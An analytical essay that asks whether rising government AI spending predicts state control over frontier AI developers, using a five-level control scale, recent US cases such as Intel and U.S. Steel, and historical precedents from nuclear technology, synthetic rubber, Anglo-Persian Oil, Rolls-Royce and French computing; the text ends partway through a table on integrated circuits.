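# Government AI Spending as a Predictor of State Control over Frontier AI

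## What is being predicted, and why spending might predict it

Some forecasters watch government spending on artificial intelligence, among other measures, for early signs that states will take control of the most capable AI systems. Governments are budgeting more for AI, and they tend to want a say in what they pay for, so a steep rise in spending might come some time before officials begin to decide what the leading AI companies build and release. The idea is plausible but hard to test as it stands, because both terms are broad. "Control" can mean anything from reporting requirements to soldiers guarding data centres, and "spending" can mean funding a minister has announced or money a company has received.

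Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for months. The finished model can write software, answer medical questions or search a computer network for weaknesses. Private companies do this work in the United States, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and mostly private companies do it in China. Hardly anyone else can afford it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the computing power behind OpenAI's GPT-4 was 10,000 times that behind its earlier GPT-2, and that another jump of that size by 2030 would need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Because the work is so expensive and needs huge, visible sites and chips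 from a handful of suppliers, a regulator can concentrate on five to ten companies.

Officials want a say both because they fear misuse and because they want to use the models themselves. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief, and officials worry about biological weapons for much the same reason. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's model Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the general public and offered it only to selected companies and organisations, which the essay interprets as a concession that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that they have seen no credible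 account of how light regulation could last once AI has real military and economic importance.

### The control scale

State control means a government's power to decide how a frontier model is built, used or released, whoever owns the company. Nationalization, the transfer of a private company or industry to state ownership, is one route to that power. It is too coarse a measure to forecast, because a government can gain much of that power without it. A five-level scale includes the intermediate steps.

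| Level | Name | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary customer or regulator | Buy the product and apply general law |
| 1 | Visibility | Obtain reports, test results or early access |
| 2 | Conditional permission | Delay a release or attach conditions to it |
| 3 | Direction | Give orders on how a company uses its capacity or its model |
| 4 | Operation | Run the development itself |

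Most technologies that armies need are at level 0. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay that argues against expecting a state takeover, gives electricity as an example. Every tank and missile depends on it, yet private firms produce most of it, and the government is a customer, often not the largest.

A 2023 US order is an example of level 1. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The order did not give officials the power to forbid a release. The government came closer to level 2 in 2026, when it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. In Belfield's description of a settled version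 of level 2, regulators would authorise or refuse deployment based on independent tests.

The clearest case of level 3 comes from the steel industry. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop operating in November. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, said he would not allow it, and added that President Trump would use a veto the government had acquired that June. The company reversed course within days. A veto is formally a level 2 power, but the score should reflect its effect, and here the government made a company keep running capacity it had wanted to idle.

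Level 4 is still hypothetical for the leading American developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government combines AGI development into a single project under its direct control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. People usually think of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as the precedent.

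Each score applies to one state, one company or model, and one date. The legal basis of the state's power doesn't affect the score, so a statute, a contract clause and a phone call all count if the company complies. Scores can fall. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and a June 2026 order replaced compulsion with a voluntary 30-day route for pre-release access, although The Cairo Review notes reports that executives now believe the government expects them to grant it. If a state directs the military uses of a model but leaves the public version alone, a scorer should record two scores rather than average them.

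### Why ownership needs its own column

The ownership share is the fraction of a company that the state owns. Recent American practice shows that it should be kept separate from the control scale, even though shareholders normally vote.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion. Intel's announcement describes the holding as passive. The government gets no board seat and no other governance or information rights, and it agrees to vote with the board on most matters. The shares therefore give it less power than a regulator at level 1, which can demand a report. The government does get some leverage from a five-year warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms, so selling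 the foundry would dilute the other shareholders. The agreement also removed the claw-back and profit-sharing conditions on $2.2 billion of earlier grants, so the government gave up some control over how its money is used even as it became a shareholder.

A stake in an AI developer could work much the same way. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the proposal in July 2026, and *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) found it unclear what such a stake would accomplish beyond a closer relationship between the companies and the government. On Intel's terms, the entry for OpenAI would show a 5 percent ownership share and no control from the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, as Quartz describes it, would instead move 50 percent of the top AI companies' equity into a public fund, on terms that give the government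 control through board seats and voting power.

At U.S. Steel, in contrast to Intel, the government appeared to gain firm control over the company's plants without any claim on its value. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for $14.1 billion in June 2025, the White House made its approval conditional on a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain corporate decisions. A lawyer whom S&P Global interviewed understood that the share would involve no equity and would serve only as a means of appointing a director. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* described the veto as personal to Trump rather than a traditional government golden share, because the company's charter required written consent from him or his representative for major decisions while he was president. In his November *Letter From the President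 to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote as holder of the golden share, a special class of preferred stock, to appoint a director and name a Commerce official to exercise his powers. Ranking Intel and U.S. Steel by the government's ownership share would therefore put them in the wrong order for government control.

### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the event it is used to predict. Building permits, for example, rise before the number of finished houses does. To be a leading indicator of state control, public spending must change before the state takes control, distinguish cases that end in control from those that don't, and be visible to someone outside the government in time.

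The lead time is the interval from a change in spending to a change in control. If a ministry takes charge of a laboratory in March and the legislature approves money for it in October, the lead time is negative, and the budget only records the takeover. Classified spending may change years before control does, but it can't help forecasters who learn of it only after control has changed.

Separation is harder to achieve, because so many governments are raising their AI budgets at once. A signal that is on nearly everywhere cannot tell one country from another. The quantity to look for is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears before the event than when no event follows:

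likelihood ratio = P(spending rises | control follows) ÷ P(spending rises | control does not follow)

Suppose, as an invented example, that spending rose sharply before 8 out of 10 state takeovers of strategic industries, and also in 8 out of 10 industries that states left alone. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1, so news of a rise should not change anyone's forecast. If spending had risen in only 2 of the 10 industries left alone, the ratio would be 4, and a rise would make a takeover more likely than previously thought. Cases in which spending rose and control did not follow are false positives, and takeovers without a prior rise are false negatives. A history of famous takeovers, however thorough, supplies only the first rate, so the ratio can't be calculated from it.

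Spending could predict state control without causing it. Both might result from something else, such as an AI model that frightens officials. Spending would still give warning if legislators approved the money before officials imposed the controls, but that seems unlikely given how slowly governments allocate money.

### From request to payment

In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request, normally early in the calendar year, for the fiscal year that starts in October. Congress may refuse the request. Congress can authorise a programme, which establishes it in law and often sets a maximum sum, but the programme cannot spend until Congress also passes an appropriation, the law that makes money available. Reconciliation funding is separate from the yearly appropriations. It passes in a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the Pentagon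 lists it as "mandatory". Once money is available, an agency signs a contract or awards a grant. The agency then pays, often in instalments as the company delivers. The figure in a contract announcement may be a ceiling that the payments never reach.

Government money can take years to reach a company. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided nearly $53 billion in chip-related funding, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). Three years later, Intel had received $2.2 billion, about a fifth of its eventual $11.1 billion. Another $5.7 billion in grants, and $3.2 billion under a programme to supply the Defense Department with secure chips, had been awarded but not yet paid. Researchers could therefore correctly date the same spending to either 2022 or 2025, and anyone who added up the request, the appropriation and the contract would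 count each dollar three times.

The stages of spending also differ in how early and how reliable they are as signals. A request comes earliest but is the least reliable, since an administration can easily make one. Payments are reliable but come late. Appropriations and signed contracts are probably the best compromise for a forecaster, but a regular appropriation can still take most of a year from the request, while an official can restrict a model with a letter. After a sudden scare, the government could easily impose controls before Congress approved any new spending.

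### How money could lead to control

A company that sells most of its output to one buyer has to accommodate that buyer. With military aircraft, for example, the government sets the specifications and decides which foreign customers may buy the product. If AI developers came to rely on defence contracts to the same degree, officials could use those contracts to get much of what they might otherwise seek by law. Their influence would depend on the government's share of the company's revenue. A contract for a few hundred million dollars might make a start-up dependent on the government but have little effect on a firm with hundreds of millions of users.

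Governments can instead spend public money on their own AI capacity, including government-owned compute (AI chips and data centres) and people who can train models on it. A government that could do without a company can negotiate harder with it, and in the extreme case the government runs the whole development itself, which is level 4. But the same spending may reduce the pressure for control, because a defence ministry with an adequate model of its own has less reason to fight a private developer over terms. Spending of this kind would predict state control over frontier AI mainly where the state's own compute comes near the frontier, and Belfield's projection of hundreds of billions of dollars gives a rough idea of what that would cost.

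The state can also come to depend on the company. Once armed forces have built a model into cyber operations, targeting or logistics, they cannot easily tolerate a supplier who might withdraw it or forbid a use. The Cairo Review predicts that a state in this position will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier's restrictions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over limits the company had set on military use, was of this kind. However, spending is a poor measure of such dependence, because software costs far less than warships and a model could become indispensable to a military command while taking up a negligible share of the defence budget.

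Government investment can also bring ownership rights. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the US government now holds shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in exchange for federal money that originally came with no such condition. Fortune (2025) quotes Trump's account of the Intel negotiation: "I think you should pay us 10% of your company". Congress had provided the money in 2022, under a different president, and the government took the shares in 2025 in return for grants it had already promised. The spending came first, but a forecaster would have found nothing in the 2022 figures to indicate that ownership would follow.

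Exchanging federal funding for equity also works only where the state has already promised a company money and can change the terms. Axios points out that the Intel stake came under the CHIPS Act and that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* lists this exchange alongside targeted taxes and government representatives on company boards. Those two options don't require the government to invest anything, and neither did the stake that OpenAI floated, which would have been a gift.

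### Control without payment

All of these mechanisms assume that a state gains control by spending money, but a state with strong legal powers may not need to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* observes that the Defense Production Act allows the president to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and to compel companies to accept contracts. The government could conceivably use the act to monopolize the computing power for frontier training, so that nobody outside its own project could build a leading model. The result would be close to nationalization, even though no company would change hands. Belfield proposes a milder measure of the same kind, which would allow only developers who submit to oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese authorities already have so many instruments, from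 model registration to party channels inside companies, that they have little need to seize anything.

The U.S. Steel veto fits this pattern. The government got it in exchange for approving a merger, so no appropriation for it would have appeared in any budget. In another case that Paoli mentions, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their sales of certain chips to China.

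Spending can be a substitute for control. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, from jhallard's personal newsletter, notes that the government has usually redirected industry by making it profitable for private firms to do what would not otherwise pay. An official who offers a subsidy has either decided against giving an order or lacks the authority to give one. If that is common, the states with the most control over their companies could spend the least for a given amount of influence, and a ranking of countries by AI budget might be the reverse of a ranking by control. Spending and control could still rise together within one country over time, as its government spends more and demands more, but evidence of that would not show how countries compare with each other, or vice versa.

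Outright takeovers do cost money, since American owners can claim compensation for property that the state takes. But that bill arrives after the decision.

### Three forecasts and the place of money in them

The best-known prediction of a government takeover is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner argues that as models improve, scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, is close. An alarming demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories may settle the matter. He thinks no government would then leave a weapon it considered decisive with start-ups that cannot protect their secrets and are run by unelected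 chief executives. He imagines a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the state, so the project need not involve literal nationalization. Such an arrangement would score 3 or 4 for control, though the state's ownership share might be small.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, Congress appropriates "trillions for chips and power" because the government has already decided to act, so the spending doesn't cause state control. He compares this to early 2020, when American officials played down Covid-19 until March and Congress then voted within weeks to spend more than a tenth of national income. If AI follows the same pattern, public spending will look unremarkable until shortly before the government takes control, and forecasters who wait for spending to rise will get almost no warning.

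A state project has had some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) records that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the manuscript's claims about imminent AGI rest on assumptions that need scrutiny, which challenges the timing more than the logic. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* challenges the logic, arguing that large-scale nationalization is expensive and that states have kept their secrets and their technological lead without it.

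*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) replied to Aschenbrenner within three months. Cheng and Katzke accept that national security concerns will draw the US government in, but they doubt that it will merge the industry into a single project. Several companies that own frontier laboratories are worth more than a trillion dollars each and have integrated the laboratories into the rest of their business. A forced transfer would meet massive legal and political resistance, and it would remove the competition to which many policymakers attribute the American lead. Above all, the government can achieve its aims by less drastic means. Cheng and Katzke therefore expect soft nationalization, in which the state gains increasing control over private AI companies through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking ownership. The methods they list range from reporting duties, through security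 clearances and licences, to golden shares and government-approved executives.

In this scheme, spending is one of many levers, and concern about security drives the use of all of them. In one illustrative scenario, rival states lure away American researchers, and Washington responds by both restricting the researchers' travel and raising funding for joint projects. In another, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones, and the government invests heavily in a partnership with AI companies while requiring them to devote substantial resources to military work. Spending and control rise together in both scenarios, so spending would confirm a change without giving advance notice of it. The forecast is weak because it uses a term that covers both an ordinary contract and a government-approved chief executive. It will therefore fit almost any future, and only a claim about a particular level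 on the control scale could turn out wrong.

The Cairo Review uses the same term and expects three stages: visibility, then conditional permission, then what it calls operational integration, which includes classified development, dependence on defence and intelligence procurement, and government direction of capacity. These stages correspond closely to levels 1 to 3. The essay treats outright nationalization as a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis, because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Four developments could push Washington towards the later stages: a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, a major training run or release that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese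 breakthrough. For China, the essay predicts tighter steering through existing channels, with formal seizure reserved for a firm that has become both central and unmanageable.

Of the three accounts, this one comes closest to treating money as a cause, but only through procurement. Procurement can make a developer dependent on the state and the state dependent on the developer, and either kind of dependence leads towards level 3. The other three triggers are not budget items. In the Fable 5 episode, as the essay reconstructs it, officials and companies improvised in response to an alarm, and spending played no visible part. If that account is right, a country's total AI budget should be a poor predictor of when levels 1 and 2 will arrive. For level 3, the figures to watch would be much narrower: the share of a developer's revenue that comes from defence and intelligence customers, and the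 number of military systems that would stop working without its model.

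## Technologies in which state money came before state control

The US government paid for atomic research before it monopolized atomic energy, and Britain subsidized a Rolls-Royce engine before it nationalized the company. Cases like these seem to support the idea that public spending predicts state control, but a historian can make almost any takeover fit this pattern by choosing an early enough payment or a late enough date for control. The rule below fixes both choices in advance, so a reader who disputes a result can see which choice produced it.

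### The coding rule

For each technology, the coder records seven things:

- the sum the state spent, in the money of the time;
- the state's share of all spending on the technology, or on the company if the state dealt with only one;
- the form of the money: purchase, grant, loan, plant or shares;
- the date of the first jump, meaning the first binding public commitment that covers at least a quarter of the cost of the work then planned;
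- the date on which the state first reached level 2 or higher on the control scale, with the level;
- the lead time between those two dates;
- the date, if any, on which the state gave the control up.

Requests and committee recommendations aren't binding, so they don't count as a jump. The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, and raising it would change the nuclear date the most.

| Case | Public money and form | State's share | First jump | Control | Lead time | Given up |
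|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear technology | $6,000 grant at first; about $2 billion by the end of 1945, mostly plant | Nearly all | February 1940 | Level 4, June 1942; by statute, August 1946 | 28 months | In part, from 1954 |
| US synthetic rubber | Plant; about $550 million for the 28 works still in state hands in 1953 | All of the main tyre-rubber plants | May 1941 | Level 3, May 1941 | None | 1955 |
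| Anglo-Persian Oil | £2.2 million, nearly all for shares | Majority of the votes | August 1914 | Level 2, August 1914 | None | 1979 to 1987 |
| Rolls-Royce | £47 million in launch aid | About 70% of the engine's estimated development cost | March 1968 | Level 3, February 1971 | Nearly 3 years | 1987 |
| French computing | Subsidies, loans and favoured orders | A large part of one firm's development costs | April 1967 | Level 2, April 1967; majority ownership, 1982 | None for control, 15 years for ownership | 1990s |

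The lead times between state funding and state control support spending as a predictor less well than the case histories do. In rubber, oil and French computing, the same decision committed the money and gave the state its power, so spending gave no advance warning. The nuclear lead time depends on counting a $6,000 grant as the start of state funding. Only the Rolls-Royce case had a lead time that a forecaster could have used, and the company went bankrupt during it.

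### Nuclear technology

In February 1940 the US Army and Navy gave Columbia University $6,000 for graphite and uranium so that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard could test whether a chain reaction was possible. Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt the previous summer that Germany might build a bomb. Hardly anyone else was paying for such experiments, so even this grant passes the one-quarter test. By November 1941 federal contracts for uranium research still totalled only about $300,000. Roosevelt put the Army in charge of building production plants in June 1942 and approved a programme of about $500 million that December. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, most of it for plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium.

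The 28-month lead would not have helped an outsider. The War Department hid the money in general Army accounts and told a few congressional leaders about it only in 1944. Even if the spending had been public, a forecaster who waited for a sum too large to be a research grant would have found the Army already in charge.

Fear of a German bomb explains both the spending and the control. Without that fear, a small physics grant would probably have led only to more physics research. The money did shape the result in one way, because the state paid for the plants from the start and so had no private industry to seize. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) likewise describes the project as a new government programme rather than a takeover. Companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide ran the plants as contractors.

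A year after Hiroshima, Congress turned the wartime arrangement into a legal monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the only legal owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission judged able to sustain a powerful chain reaction. Congress exempted research facilities that, in the Commission's opinion, could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also took title to all existing and future fissionable material and had to compensate previous holders.

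The Act needs a separate score for each activity. Congress let the Commission demand reports from holders of uranium and thorium ore, which is level 1. Transferring the ore after mining required a licence, which is level 2, and the Commission could requisition supplies, which comes close to level 3. The state reached level 4 only in the production of fissionable material. Even there, private contractors could operate the Commission's plants, subject to frequent inspection, while the president decided each year how much material they would produce.

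According to a history of the Commission on ICAAD's website, the state owned the plants and reactors because of the need for security. Wartime spending made that policy easy to adopt, since the government already owned every large plant, but it doesn't explain why Congress wanted to keep them. Congress could have sold them, as it later sold the rubber works.

The state gave up only part of its monopoly. From 1954 private companies could build and run nuclear power plants under federal licence, as EBSCO recounts. A 1964 act also allowed private ownership of the nuclear material, but Congress specified that this did not reduce the Commission's authority to regulate, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Civil nuclear power thus fell to level 2, while weapons production stayed at level 4.

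### Synthetic rubber

The rubber programme is a better test of budget plans because officials revised them often and openly. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, follows the revisions almost month by month.

At the start of the Second World War, the United States imported almost all its rubber from the other side of the world. Standard Oil of New Jersey held rights to German processes for making synthetic rubber, and in January 1939 its executives offered to share what they knew with the military. In July 1940, soon after the fall of France, a government advisory committee settled on plants with a capacity of 100,000 tons a year, a figure it reached by adding up how much each interested company wanted to build. That November Jesse Jones, who ran the federal lending agencies, cut the plan to 40,000 tons and about $25 million, with the government paying three-quarters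 of the direct cost.

Then the alarm subsided. Germany had not invaded Britain, American business was good, and by February 1941 the programme was on hold. In March Jones's officials proposed four small plants that would together make 2,500 tons a year. That spring the German army overran Yugoslavia and Greece and attacked Crete. On 21 May officials and companies met to settle a revived 40,000-ton programme. The government would finance and own every plant, and the companies would build and run them for their costs plus a fee. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, the planned capacity rose to 400,000 tons.

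In March 1941, spending plans suggested that the state's role would shrink, but two months later it took full ownership. The plans rose and fell with the war news. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, a business-history paper, also attributes much of the delay to Jones's reliance on his own judgement, so the timing depended partly on one sceptical official.

Level 3 is more accurate than level 4, despite full government ownership. The government could order capacity and cancel it, but it had no technical staff able to judge what it was buying, and it let the companies choose their own processes. The chemical firm Koppers chose one that used benzol, which was very scarce, and officials withdrew its authorization five months later. Canada also built a state-owned rubber works and at first hired private operators. After the war it set up a public company with its own staff, and by 1951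 that company ran all the operations. Canada reached level 4 on the control scale because of this staff, since the kind of plant and the form of public money were the same in both countries.

Federal funding gave the government even less control over research. For about a decade after the war, the government paid companies and universities to look for a full replacement for natural rubber. Three tyre companies eventually made one, apparently through private research kept separate from the public programme. Solo complains that the government did not run the public research but "merely paid for it". Within a single industry, then, some public money came with state ownership, while the research funding gave the state little say.

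The government kept its synthetic rubber plants long after the emergency. In 1949, they produced 341,000 of the country's 394,000 long tons of synthetic rubber, or 87 percent, according to figures in a 1950 message from President Truman to Congress (American Presidency Project). Truman wanted to sell the plants, but the Korean War delayed the sale, and officials restarted all the idle plants for general-purpose rubber (Truman Library, 1952). In 1953, TIME reported an asking price of $350 million for the remaining 28 plants, about $200 million below their original cost.

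The sale went through in 1955. Nearly every plant went to the company that had been running it, and most of the plants that made the finished rubber received no other bids. The buyers had to accept a ten-year clause under which the government could ask for equivalent capacity within 180 days. Solo thought the clause was weak because a buyer could plead a shortage of labour or materials, and such shortages were likely in the kind of crisis that would lead the government to invoke the clause.

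### Anglo-Persian Oil

In June 1914 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, asked the House of Commons for £2.2 million to buy into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the ancestor of BP. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), the official record of the debate, contains his full explanation of how a purchase had grown into a takeover.

The navy had built, begun or adapted nearly 250 ships to burn oil, and some of them could never use coal. Oil prices had more than doubled in a few years, and Standard Oil and Royal Dutch-Shell dominated supply. The Admiralty therefore began negotiating a twenty-year contract with Anglo-Persian, a still independent company with a concession over about half a million square miles of Persia. Officials then realised that the contract would greatly increase the company's value. Churchill asked why the state should not own a share of an enterprise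 that it was "bound to help and bound to enrich".

Of the five cases, this comes closest to one in which money caused control. But the money was future spending on fuel, which the state needed because of its earlier spending on ships. An analyst who tracked public payments to oil companies would therefore have missed the state's dependence on oil. The source of the £2.2 million would also have given no warning, because the Treasury took it from past surpluses and needed no new tax or loan.

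The government paid most of the money after it had gained control. Churchill told the Commons that a first payment of about £100,000, less than a twentieth of the total, would secure the state's votes and the right to appoint directors. *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* (Henry, 2021) dates Parliament's approval to 7 July, before the First World War, but the bill was still before the House of Lords on 7 August, three days after Britain entered the war. One peer said that he would have raised grave questions about it a month earlier, but that full discussion was no longer possible (Hansard, 1914). The war didn't prompt the purchase, but it spared ministers a dispute over it.

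The government's two directors could veto any resolution of the board, although the other directors could appeal to the Treasury and the Admiralty. A Treasury letter of 20 May 1914 listed the matters of general policy in which the government expected to use the veto, such as:

- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy;
- a sale of the business or a change in its status;
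- new exploitation and the siting of wells;
- sales to foreigners, or long contracts that might endanger the navy's supply.

The government promised to interfere as little as possible in everything else. Despite the majority stake, this is a narrow version of level 2. Ministers published the letter only in 1929, when critics wanted them to make the company lower its petrol prices and they declined (Hansard, 1929). For the fifteen years before that, an outsider would have known that the veto existed but had only a general description of how the government meant to use it.

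After the state acquired control, it had to keep spending to maintain it. When the company issued new shares in 1919, ministers asked for another £2.05 million to preserve the government's majority (Hansard, 1919). Sir Frederick Banbury, who had opposed the first purchase, complained that such investments always led to requests for more money. Someone who plotted the two payments without noting when the state gained its veto could easily mistake the second for a sign of growing control.

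The state's holding in BP lasted more than seventy years. It grew in 1975 as a by-product of the Bank of England's rescue of Burmah Oil, a private company from which the Bank bought a further 20.1 percent of BP (Hansard, 1978). The state sold shares for about £560 million in 1977, which reduced its holding to 51 percent (Hansard, 1977). Another sale in 1979 reduced it to about 46 percent (Hansard, 1979), and the government put the rest up for sale in 1987.

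### Rolls-Royce

In March 1968 Rolls-Royce won the contract to supply its new RB211 engine for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. Britain's Labour government promised £47 million in launch aid, about 70 percent of the estimated development cost, to be repaid through a levy on engines sold. The engine proved far harder to build than expected, and by late 1970 the estimate had risen from about £65 million to about £170 million, while the price Lockheed would pay was largely fixed.

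Edward Heath's Conservatives took office in 1970 promising to stop propping up failing firms. They offered Rolls-Royce another £42 million, provided that accountants first examined its figures. The company called in a receiver on 4 February 1971. The government announced that it would buy the parts of the business that mattered to defence and to airlines, and Parliament passed the necessary act within two weeks.

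The first jump in state funding came nearly three years before the takeover, so in this case an outsider did have time to notice it. It is less clear what they could have inferred from it. The launch aid helped Rolls-Royce accept a contract that it could not afford to fulfil, and in that sense public money contributed to the company's failure and nationalization. But air forces depended on its engines, and ministers would have found it very hard to let the business close, whatever had bankrupted it. The estimate of development costs was a better warning than the subsidy, because it nearly tripled while the launch aid stayed the same until the final months.

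As sole owner, the government decided whether to continue the RB211 and negotiated new terms with Lockheed, which puts the case at level 3. The car business returned to private ownership in 1973, and the government sold the engine company on the stock market in 1987.

### Plan Calcul and Bull

In July 1966, President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, in response to two American actions. General Electric had bought control of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker, in 1964, and the US government had held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government arranged the merger of several smaller firms into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). Under an agreement of April 1967, CII received subsidies and loans in return for developing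 an agreed range of machines, and officials steered public bodies towards buying them.

The state therefore had a say over CII's products from the moment it began to pay, although private groups owned the shares. It used much more power in 1975, when President Giscard d'Estaing's government decided that CII would leave a computer venture with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands and merge with Bull, which by then belonged largely to the American firm Honeywell. This was a level 3 decision. Public money also eased the merger, so the largest change in control before 1982 was partly a rescue of a company that could not support itself.

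François Mitterrand's Socialist government took majority ownership of the merged company in 1982 and cut Honeywell's holding from 47 percent to about 20. Counting from 1967, state money came fifteen years before state control, which is too long a lead to be of much use for prediction. For most of that time, the state was also funding a different company, CII, to compete with Bull. The election that brought Mitterrand to power explains the date of the takeover far better than the computing budget does. The alliance of the French left had named Honeywell-Bull as a nationalization target in its 1972 programme, and in 1982 the government also took over banks and several large industrial groups. Later governments returned Bull to private ownership during the 1990s.

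### What predicts nationalization in a larger sample

All five cases ended in state control, so estimating a likelihood ratio also requires technologies such as semiconductors, where public spending was heavy but state control stayed light. For oil, though, economists have collected data on enough takeovers to look for predictors statistically. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* that governments are more likely to nationalize when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak.

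In an earlier VoxEU summary of their research, the three economists counted 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002, extending data compiled by Stephen Kobrin. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were at historic highs. They almost stopped in the 1980s and 1990s, then resumed when prices recovered. Because rich and poor countries differ in many ways, the economists also compared each country with itself over time and found that nationalizations were more likely when its institutions were weaker.

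They argue that a government should do better by leaving private oil companies in place and taxing them more when prices rise, because private companies are usually more efficient. But this requires the government to promise not to seize the fields, and no outside court can enforce that promise. When prices are very high, the government can gain more from a seizure than it would lose in future revenue, so it may break the promise unless a legislature or some other check restrains it.

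Public spending on the industry plays no part in this account, in which foreign companies supplied the capital and expertise and governments took over what they had built. The study doesn't test public spending as a rival predictor, so it can't show that spending is irrelevant. It does suggest tracking the value of what a government could seize and the strength of the institutions that might stop it. It is uncertain how well the result applies to technology companies in their home country, because domestic owners have votes, lawyers and allies in the legislature that a foreign oil company may lack.

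### Features that recur

State spending led most reliably to state control when the government paid for plants and kept ownership of them, as it did for uranium and rubber. Spending on plants is therefore more informative to a forecaster than grants, but only when the money is committed, because the state owns the plants from the start and there is no later takeover to predict. In the rubber programme, however, the state owned the factories but had no engineers of its own, so it still relied on the companies to decide how to make the product. Spending on technical staff may therefore be a better indicator of a move to level 4 than much larger spending on buildings.

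Whether the state was the only buyer mattered less consistently. The American state was the only lawful customer for bomb material and easily dictated terms. In 1914 the British navy was one of many customers in the world oil market and planned to get less than half of its oil from Persia, but its contract was still large enough to transform one small company.

Secrecy makes the evidence less reliable. American officials concealed the Manhattan Project's accounts, and the British kept secret both the prices in the oil contract and the exact limits of the veto. Estimates based on the published record will therefore tend to date the money too late and get the level of control wrong. Both errors are most likely in military programmes, where the state has the strongest reasons to want control.

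In the rescues, state money and state control increased together because private finance had run out. Rolls-Royce is the clearest example, and the merger of CII with Bull was similar in some ways. Even in 1914, part of the British money went to repay loans that Anglo-Persian had recently taken from its parent company and other backers to develop the oil field. In such cases, a supplier's accounts are likely to give earlier warning of state control than the government's, particularly if the armed forces already depend on what the supplier makes.

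## Technologies in which money and control came apart

US agencies spent heavily on integrated circuits, commercial rockets and Covid vaccines, but private companies still made most of the decisions. These cases are needed for comparison because the five state-controlled technologies alone cannot show whether spending predicts control. The US government has also taken over railways, telephone networks and steel mills on which it had spent little.

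### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958, without government funding but with military buyers in mind, as Slomovic (1988) recounts in *Anteing Up*. The Air Force then gave the company a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea. Private buyers held back, and even IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 computers. The circuits went into large-scale production because NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force chose them soon afterwards for the Minuteman II missile.

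At first the federal government was the only customer. The sums below are in millions of dollars, and the figures for 1962 to 1964 are partly estimates.

| Year | All shipments | Federal purchases | Other buyers | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
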